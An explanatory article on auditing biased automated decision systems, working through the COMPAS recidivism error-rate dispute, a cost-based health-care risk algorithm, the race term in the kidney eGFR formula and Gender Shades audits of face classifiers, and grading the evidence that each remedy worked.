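# Biased and harmful AI systems in practice: what audits found, what was repaired and what worked

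## What are a biased AI system, a bias audit and a remedy?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that score, rank or sort people in ways that affect how they are treated. Hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, courts to estimate who will commit another crime, benefit offices to choose claims for investigation, and employers to sift applications. Some follow a short set of rules, while others use statistical models that find which features go with which outcomes in records of past cases and apply those patterns to new people. Chatbots and image generators produce text or pictures instead of scores, but they raise the same concern when their output treats groups of people differently.

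A biased AI system usually involves two organisations, the vendor that builds it and the deployer that uses it on people. Its model learns to predict one quantity, called the target, which may be a poor measure of what the deployer cares about. Even if race and sex are not inputs, the model's predictions can reflect them through proxies, which are features, such as a postcode, that carry information about a protected characteristic. A bias audit tests whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. A remedy is any response to a discovered harm, from retraining the model to compensating the people it hurt.

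Bias is harder to define. Chouldechova (2017) wrote in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, but an auditor still needs something to measure. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide written mainly for health-care organisations, calls an algorithm biased if two people with the same score have different basic needs depending on their race. Another common test is whether people in one group suffer more of the algorithm's mistakes. The two tests gave opposite results for the same software in 2016, even though they sound similar.

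### Counting errors in the COMPAS scores

The software was COMPAS, a product of the US company Northpointe that gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of committing another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper behind the US newsroom's 2016 investigation, describes how its reporters tested the scores. Through a public records request they obtained data on all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the scores from before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and mostly defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. They counted a defendant as flagged if the score was above 4, where the company's "low" label ends. Such a cut-off is a threshold. For black and white defendants with two years of records, the counts were:

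| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The usual audit measures all come from dividing some of these numbers by others, and most of the argument is about the denominator.

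- The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted condition is true. Here 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended.
- The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the system flags: 59% and 35%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among people who should not be. That is 805 of 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, or 45%, and 349 of 1,488 white ones, or 23%.
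- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share missed among people who did reoffend: 28% and 48%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of mistakes among flagged people: 805 of 2,174, or 37%, and 349 of 854, or 41%. Subtract it from 1 and the result is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that were right: 63% and 59%.

The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. It comes from hiring, where selection is the good outcome. In Broward County, the good outcome was the low-risk label, which 41% of black and 65% of white defendants received, so the ratio is 0.63. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring, treats anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the rule has become a general convention in fairness research. The ratio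 detects disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever its intent. It doesn't measure errors, so an employer could pass by choosing the wrong people from every group at the same rate.

The rule is losing its official standing in the United States. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, then dropped the guidelines from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind them too. The National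 Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and that no final rule had yet been issued.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica focused on errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be flagged, while white defendants who did reoffend were more often rated low risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It argued that a flag meant the same thing for both groups, since flagged defendants reoffended at similar rates, 63% and 59%. It also objected to the threshold, saying that counting medium scores as flags along with high ones inflated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the disparity grew to threefold when only "high" scores counted as flags.

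Chouldechova tested both positions on the same data and found support for both. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, meaning that at a given score about the same share of black and white defendants reoffended. Predictive values also matched at thresholds of 4 and higher. But error rates differed across the range of thresholds. With age, sex, criminal history and the seriousness of the charge held constant, the odds of being wrongly flagged were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6 times without the adjustment.

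The explanation is arithmetic. Take a group in which a share p has the condition. The system catches a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so true positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. By the definition of PPV, every true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share of people without the condition, gives the false positive rate:

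FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is Chouldechova's identity, and it holds for any system that sorts people into flagged and not flagged. Suppose that in two groups 60% of flags are right (PPV = 0.6) and the system misses 40% of the people with the condition (FNR = 0.4). In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, it catches 300 of the 500 people with the condition and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 0.40. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.3, it catches 180 of the 300 people with the condition and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 0.17. Flags are equally reliable in both groups and misses are equally common, but someone without the condition is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

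So with unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the predictive value cannot all be equal. (Strictly, the system has to make at least some false flags and catch at least some people. One that never flags anybody wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it misses many cases.)

All this assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate, which is a large assumption in criminal justice because the records show arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the base rates are wrong, and every error rate that depends on them may be wrong too. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important data mistake in the two-year Broward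 County files, so the counts are safer to use as a worked example than as exact rates of reoffending.

### What the conflict leaves open

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a companion result for scores at about the same time as Chouldechova. The problem is much older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already shown that their definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

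These theorems rule out eliminating the gaps between groups on every measure at once, but they allow several gaps to narrow together. People often overstate this limit. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, for example, wrote in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another", which is too strong. If a better model raises PPV to 0.8 and lowers FNR to 0.2 in both of the earlier groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the false positive rates fall to 0.20 and about 0.09. The gap between them narrows from 23 points to 11, and no other gap opens.

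Trade-offs do arise when the model stays the same and only the thresholds change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with two groups. At a common threshold of 0.50, the false positive rate is 26.7% for group A and 9.3% for group B, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. If the threshold drops to 0.30 for group B alone, its members face almost the same error rates as group A's, with 26.9% for false positives and 26.6% for false negatives. But the identity implies that the share of group B's flags that are correct falls from 68.5% to about 54%, compared with 73.1% for group A. On false positives, the change is also levelling down, which means making groups equal by worsening the position of the better-off group without helping the other. Group B gets nearly three times as many false flags, and group A gets no fewer. Whether the change is worth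 it depends on what happens to the people flagged. Group B benefits from the drop in missed cases if they get medical help, but probably not if they are detained.

Chouldechova estimated that lowering COMPAS's false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while holding its predictive value for black defendants at the white level, would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. But the range of possible error rates widens quickly if the predictive values for the two groups may differ a little.

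In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) divided the possible values into a grid and counted the combinations that kept both error rates and the predictive value within a set tolerance between groups. With no tolerance there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates; allowing gaps of up to 10 points gave 199,314. At a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then searched five real datasets. For predicting employment in New York, they found solutions across four racial groups however many people the system selected. For the German-language exam results of rural and urban pupils in Ukraine, where base rates differed by 18 points, they found none. The search used the true outcomes to select people, so it shows only that solutions exist in principle, and a developer who has to predict those outcomes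 may never find them.

Base rates may change as people adjust their behavior to the decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal predictive values can coexist in a theoretical model where people adjust in this way.

Smola and Smola proved that whenever two groups' data differ at all, even if their base rates are equal, a system can satisfy every item on a finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another one. Passing an audit therefore shows only that a system met the chosen measures, and choosing them means deciding which harm matters. Where a false positive sends someone to jail, there is a strong case for using the false positive rate. Where a flag only triggers a second look, missed cases may matter more. For its welfare model, Amsterdam chose a different measure, the number of people wrongly flagged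 as a share of the whole group.

### What different auditors can see

The available data often determine which measure an auditor can use. Selection rates require only the decisions and each person's group. The false discovery rate also requires the true outcome for everyone the system flagged. The false positive rate requires the true outcomes for unflagged people too, which an agency that investigates only flagged cases never collects.

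In an internal audit, the vendor's or deployer's own staff test the system. They can see more than other auditors, including the code, training data, logs and usually outcomes, which specialists call white-box access. But they also answer to the organisation whose product they are judging.

In a commissioned audit, an outside firm gets the access its contract provides, typically to documents and some controlled testing (grey-box access). Papers disagree on what to call these firms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor external, while *AI auditing* (2024) calls the same auditor internal because a contract ties it to the company. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that a paid "third party" may not amount to external oversight at all. Asking who pays, who picks the system and who controls the data is safer than relying on these labels.

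Audits required by law, such as those for some hiring tools in New York City, usually work like commissioned audits, because the company still hires the auditor and hands over the material. The law sometimes also specifies which numbers the audit must include. Regulators who investigate for themselves can often go further. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists system documentation and logs among the things regulators review.

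Journalists, academics and campaigners carry out outsider audits, and they don't need an invitation from the company. They choose what to audit and what to publish, but they normally have only black-box access, which means they can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. Some use the law to get more data. ProPublica used Florida's open-records law, and *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber's pay and pricing, relied on people's legal right to request the data a company holds about them. *AI auditing* points out that outsider auditors also risk retaliation from the company.

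Being unable to see inside a model seems to matter less for measuring a gap between groups than for detecting a developer who gives auditors false answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data and had simulated auditors estimate the difference in average prediction between two groups. When the auditor had a reasonably large model of its own for the analysis, more queries cut the error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the audited model's inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In a separate experiment, the developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Auditors who saw only final predictions did no better than chance at detecting this, however much data they had. These were toy models with five inputs, so the direction of the results is more reliable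 than the sizes. Still, the results suggest that more data would not help auditors detect such swaps if they work only from outputs the company has supplied, as many hired auditors do.

### Kinds of remedy

The right remedy depends on the cause of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues distinguish systems that predict the right quantity, but inaccurately for some groups, from systems that predict the wrong quantity. In their experience, the second problem is far more common. It is also harder to notice, since a model can predict the wrong quantity very accurately for everyone and so pass routine checks. Developers can fix it by retraining the model to predict something closer to what the deployer cares about.

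If the target is sound but the data are thin, better data may help. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, perform worse on black patients, probably because their developers relied mostly on data from white patients. When developers can't get new data, they can reweight the data they have, giving some training examples more influence than others. They can also leave the model alone and adjust its output, by setting a new threshold or by changing a ranking so that people from different groups appear near the top in chosen proportions. Adjusting the output takes little time or money, but it leaves what the model has learned unchanged.

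Other remedies change how a system is used more than how it works. A deployer can restrict it to certain tasks, require a person to confirm its output, suspend it or withdraw it permanently. Withdrawal ends that system's errors, but the process that replaces it is often a human one whose bias nobody has measured. None of these steps helps people already harmed, who can be compensated with money, a reversed decision or a cleared record.

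### How good is the evidence that a remedy worked?

Announcements of repairs are much more common than measurements of them, and the measurements vary in strength. From weakest to strongest, the evidence comes in four grades:

1. A promised fix. The vendor or deployer says that it has changed something or will, and publishes no results.
2. A simulated gain. Someone tests the changed system on stored or artificial data and the disparity shrinks, but nobody's treatment has changed yet.
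3. A gain measured in use by the owner. The vendor or deployer compares real outcomes before and after the change.
4. A gain measured in use by outsiders. People with no stake in the system find the improvement in its real results.

Simulated gains rank low because conditions change once a system is in use. Vadlamani and colleagues list the usual reasons: the population changes, users adapt to the output, and the model is only one part of a longer process. A simulation can also make a remedy look better than it is, depending on the benchmark used. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced hiring data seemed to bring groups to parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured against data from an audit study.

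An owner's measurement in real use is much stronger evidence, but the owner chooses the measure, the period and whether to publish. Outsiders don't have that conflict of interest but often lack data, so a careful internal study can be more informative than a thin external one. The grades record who made the measurement and where, which is only part of what makes a finding believable. At any grade, a claim of improvement also needs a baseline, preferably the same measure taken on a comparable population before the change.

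## Did changing what a health-care algorithm predicts reduce its racial bias?

Changing what the algorithm predicts greatly reduced its racial bias in tests on stored data. Whether patients ever benefited is unknown, because nobody seems to have published results from live care. The algorithm chose people for extra medical help by predicting how much their care would cost, and it is the best-known example of a system designed to predict the wrong thing. There is much better evidence for a second case, a formula for kidney function. Its remedy reached more than 21,000 patients, and several research groups have measured the results.

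### How equal scores hid unequal sickness

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), published in *Science*, examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained its inputs, scores and later outcomes, which outsiders almost never get. They did not name the vendor, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 124* lists press reports that the developer was Optum, and that New York regulators wrote to the head of UnitedHealth, its parent company, after the study came out.

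The study covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the program. It asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients above the 55th percentile.

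Black and white patients with the same score had nearly identical costs in the following year. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse anemia and poorer kidney function.

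With cost as the outcome, the hospital software could pass the kind of test Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS, but it failed with illness as the outcome because the link between illness and spending differed by race. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. The researchers suggest this gap may arise because poorer patients struggle with transport or time off work even when they have insurance, and because black patients trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. In a randomized trial the researchers cite, black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was black.

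The count of chronic conditions is itself an imperfect measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues concede in their 2021 playbook that patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If black patients see doctors less often, the true gap in health was probably larger than the study found.

The playbook describes the same flaw in other tools. Nearly all US emergency departments decide who is seen first using an index based partly on how much care staff expect a patient to use, an amount that also varies with race and insurance. At one academic medical center, the team asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss. The index caught these conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

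### What a new target changed in the data

According to the abstract of the *Science* paper, removing the disparity would raise the black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by swapping patients, not by building a new model. They replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with black patients below it whenever the black patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally sick. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year that the software was trying to predict, which no real system could know in advance, and they only moved black patients in and white patients out. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of how large the disparity was than as a forecast of what a repaired system would do.

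For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Race was again not an input, and the models differed only in their targets. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the results were:

| Target | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
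| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the black share of the patients it ranked as highest-risk. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs its extra-care program partly to save money, so the vendor had some reason to predict cost. But the researchers point out that these programs mostly work by preventing medical crises and do not lower costs overall. If so, illness or avoidable cost is a better target than total cost.

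Having doctors review the scores made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were black, which was 19.2%. Picking patients at random within each score band, while keeping the band's actual enrollment rate, would have produced a share of 18.3%. Enrolling those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have produced 29.2%.

The other well-known figure, an 84% reduction in bias, comes from later work with the vendor. The researchers took no money from the vendor and contacted it only after finishing their analysis. The vendor repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the vendor then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted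 cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

The evidence is good, with a clear baseline and a very large dataset, but it shows only a simulated gain. In 2019 the researchers described adding the improvements to the product as a goal for a future version. In their playbook two years later, they called retrained algorithms "far more fair", but the figures they gave for this case were the earlier ones from stored data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for spotting biased targets and returns to the cost example, again using stored data. No published study appears to show whether the vendor released the new target, how many hospitals adopted it or whether more sick black patients got extra help.

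### A kidney formula that used race

The playbook advises organisations to worry more about what an algorithm predicts than about its inputs, because the model that predicted costs was biased even though it didn't use race. In the kidney case, however, race was an input, and the remedy was to remove it.

Doctors judge how well kidneys work from the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), where a higher result means healthier kidneys. Laboratories calculate it with a clinical formula, not machine learning. The formula combines a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, with a few fixed numbers that researchers fitted to data from past studies. In 1999 researchers added an adjustment for black patients. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the adjustment was based on some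 studies with small numbers of black patients and a false theory about differences in creatinine.

A widely used 2009 version of the equation multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was black. This mattered most near 20, the level at which US patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant. If the unadjusted result is 18, a white patient qualifies, but a black patient's result becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is too high. The black patient qualifies only when the unadjusted result falls to 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3. If kidney function declines by 2 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months, none of which counts as waiting time for the black patient.

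The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, responded by prohibiting formulas that include race, effective July 27, 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this did not apply to black patients already on the waiting list, who may have lost time under the old formula. A second rule, in force since January 5, 2023, gave that time back. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains that the hospital has to document a test on which a black candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or lower without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that test. Hospitals had until January 3, 2024, to review their existing lists.

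### What happened to waiting times and transplants

By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a correction, HealthDay reports. The median gain was 1.7 years, which is large compared with the average wait of three to five years. By then, 7,484 of the candidates with corrections had received a kidney, though some would have received one without the correction.

The strongest evidence that the policy increased transplants comes from a study that Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 candidates, of whom 56,344 were black, according to ConsultantLive, and compared transplant rates before and after January 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the rate for black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly, and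 white patients still had the highest rate. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the increase appeared both among black patients listed before starting dialysis and among those listed afterward. The researchers work at Boston hospitals rather than for the network, although the senior author directs one hospital's transplant program. The study was not randomized, so something else that changed in early 2023 could explain part of the rise.

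Lyden and colleagues had found a similar pattern earlier, in registry data on 166,099 adults from 14 months before the policy to 14 months after it. After they adjusted for differences such as age, diagnosis and insurance, the rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for black candidates but not for others. Deaths on the waiting list were falling for both groups, with no apparent difference between them, so there was no sign at that point that the correction had reduced these deaths.

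The network's own figures are harder to interpret. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it, a period that also includes the waiting-time corrections. Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Among black recipients, the share who got a kidney before needing dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%. A black candidate's chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%, comparing only the year before the ban with the year after. That last gain looks less impressive because the chance rose just as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%, and they were not eligible for corrections. White candidates' chance rose from 20.6% to 21.8%.

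L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who was not involved in the 2026 study, wrote that the findings suggest the correction did not harm people of other races. That may be slightly too generous, because donor kidneys are scarce and moving one person up the list moves others down. Any places those patients lost, however, were ones a faulty formula had given them. The total number of transplants also rose by 11% between Li's two periods, so other groups could lose some priority without their transplant rates falling.

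The larger problem is that the remedy missed some patients who were owed it. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, but some of the other candidates were also owed one. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 black patients whom one transplant center considered eligible. Of these, 109 received corrections and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Staff often had to find tests done years earlier in other health systems, and Khazanchi suspects that some centers had more resources for the search than others. Some patients have no earlier tests to find because they first learn that they have kidney disease when their kidneys fail. The cost model had a similar weakness, since people who have had less care leave fewer records of their illness.

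Restored waiting time also doesn't help patients who have already died or become too ill for surgery. Black patients have sued the hospital Cedars-Sinai and UNOS, the nonprofit that has run the network under a federal contract. The Daily Journal reports that a federal judge was considering whether to let the case proceed as a class action.

### The argument over removing race

The main objection to dropping the race adjustment is that it could make some black patients look sicker than they are. In the data behind the old equations, black patients had better kidney function on average than others with the same creatinine level. MDedge quotes a 2020 commentary in which Andrew Levey, one of the developers of the equations, and coauthors called for "a more cautious approach" that would keep the estimates accurate without disadvantaging any racial group. They proposed telling patients that the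 formula uses race, accommodating those who do not want to identify themselves by race, and carefully using cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function.

How much this matters depends on the decision. For a transplant candidate, an estimate that is too high can delay a transplant by years, while one that is too low brings an earlier place on the waiting list. For drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, the risk is an estimate that is too low, which may lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose or withhold the drug. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) announced in June that a coalition of leading US pharmacy organisations had backed race-free equations for decisions about medication. Their support carries weight because they have the most reason to worry about dosing, but it is expert agreement rather than a measurement of what happened to patients.

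The standard replacement, published in 2021, also refitted the whole equation instead of just deleting the race term. This lowered the results slightly for black patients and raised them slightly for everyone else, so the error does not all fall on one group. It also means that other patients reach the threshold of 20 a little later than before, which is a mild form of levelling down.

In The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), David Jones, a Harvard professor who studies the culture of medicine, says many race-adjusted tools began as well-intentioned attempts to do well by black patients, but people did not check carefully enough how they worked in practice. Many doctors and hospital systems are still fighting to keep them. In March 2025, race or ethnicity still played some part in 42 risk calculators and in decisions about 15 medications, among other uses. But a growing number of medical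 specialties and institutions are giving up such tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The transplant network went further in October 2024 by removing race from the index that rates the quality of donated kidneys (OPTN, 2025).

Other critics think changing the formula does too little. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes a study which found that a new equation would probably not be enough to achieve health equity. Black patients are about three times as likely as white patients to progress to kidney failure, and many never reach the transplant list or reach it late. In Li's figures, the share of black candidates who were already on dialysis when they joined the list fell from 75% in the two years before the ban to 71% in the two years after it.

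## Do companies fix a product when researchers publish its failures?

In the health-care study, the researchers did not name the vendor and worked with it privately. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) instead reported the error rates of three face-analysis products and named the companies that sold them. By August 2018, all three companies had released much more accurate versions. Publicity probably helped, although the evidence covers only a few companies and one task, guessing whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Twitter went further after users complained about its photo cropping in 2020. It tested the complaints, published the results and stopped using the algorithm for most photos.

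### What Gender Shades measured

The three products were gender classifiers, which label a photo of a face "male" or "female". Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, sold them to developers to build into their own software. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that existing tests missed failures, because about 80% of the people in one standard photo set and 86% in another had lighter skin. They built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

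In April and May 2017, the classifiers gave the wrong label to these percentages of each group:

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

(The paper describes these rates as 1 − PPV, but its numbers only add up if they are the share of each group's faces that the software mislabelled.)

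Splitting the results by sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Face++, for example, was more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

Poor photos could have explained some of this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. So the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were good and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the training data and cautioned that skin color might not be the whole cause. The data may also have contained too few examples of certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

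### The retest

The researchers sent the paper to the companies in December 2017, and the New York Times reported the findings the following February. IBM released a new version within 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii each took about six months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then ran the same photos through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company, neither of which *Gender Shades* had covered. The error rates, in percent, were:

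| | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | no test | 8.7 | no test | 31.4 |
| Kairos | no test | 6.6 | no test | 22.5 |

The gaps narrowed because the products made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women, while error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed below 1% in both years. IBM made the least progress and still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. Its own test, on a replica of the photo set, had produced an error rate of only 3.5% for this group, but IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The outside researchers counted every answer.

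### Did publication cause the improvement?

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) gives the usual reading that public results broken down by group can push companies to make real changes. Statements from IBM and Microsoft support this reading. Both companies mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates and stressed the importance of better data. Megvii's error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most, but this improvement is harder to trace to the audit because the company said little in the English-language press.

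Amazon's error rate suggests that progress across the industry doesn't explain the improvement. The audit hadn't named Amazon, but the company had at least as much money and expertise as IBM, so it should have benefited from any general progress too. Yet its error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 was close to those of IBM and Face++ before the audit. The fact that darker-skinned women gained most isn't evidence against general progress, because lighter-skinned men had almost no errors left to remove.

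This comparison has weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose them at random, but picked Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with *Gender Shades*. Kairos knew about the problem and still lagged, which could mean that companies respond more to being named in an audit than to learning about the problem, or just that a small company needs longer. Buolamwini was also measuring the effect of her own audit.

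The case is stronger because something similar happened again. *Actionable Auditing* named Amazon in early 2019, and Amazon released a new version. In October 2019, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no public audit had covered, on photos of 80 celebrities. In gender classification, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Celebrity photos may be easier than parliamentary portraits, so Amazon's result is not directly comparable with its 31.4% error rate a year earlier. However, the photos were evidently not easy for Clarifai. Publication looks like a real cause of the improvement, but there are too few companies to tell how much it contributed.

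### Better on the test, but in use?

The celebrity study also found that the improvement was narrow. When estimating age instead of gender, Microsoft's and Amazon's products were least accurate for darker-skinned women, about 29 percentage points below the best group. Age is harder to estimate, and Amazon's product was right only 58% of the time overall, even with an eight-year margin. Still, Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

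Photo quality also matters. Buolamwini and Gebru had deliberately chosen easy pictures, with steady lighting and people facing the camera, and expected higher error rates on harder ones. *Two-Face* (2021) added visual noise to several photo sets and tested Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ again. With the noise added, Microsoft's accuracy on the celebrity photos differed by at least 30% between white and Black people on every task. Artificial noise is harsher than most ordinary blur or bad light, but the result shows that a system with near-equal scores on clean portraits can still have large differences under worse conditions.

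The original test left some people out because it used only the labels "male" and "female", assigned from names, titles and appearance. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 study which found that commercial services, including Microsoft's and IBM's, consistently did worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people. Improving a gender classifier also doesn't necessarily improve face matching, the technology police use to identify suspects.

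This evidence is stronger than an improvement shown only in simulation, but weaker than one that outsiders measured in everyday use. Outsiders tested the products that customers were buying, but on a fixed set of photos. Nobody seems to have measured whether people using the apps and services built on these products encountered fewer errors.

Accuracy was also arguably the wrong goal. Raji and colleagues point out that gender classification can reinforce stereotypes and exclude people even when it gives the expected answer. Collecting more varied faces can also cause harm. IBM responded to the audit partly by building a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photos on the website Flickr, without the consent of the people in them.

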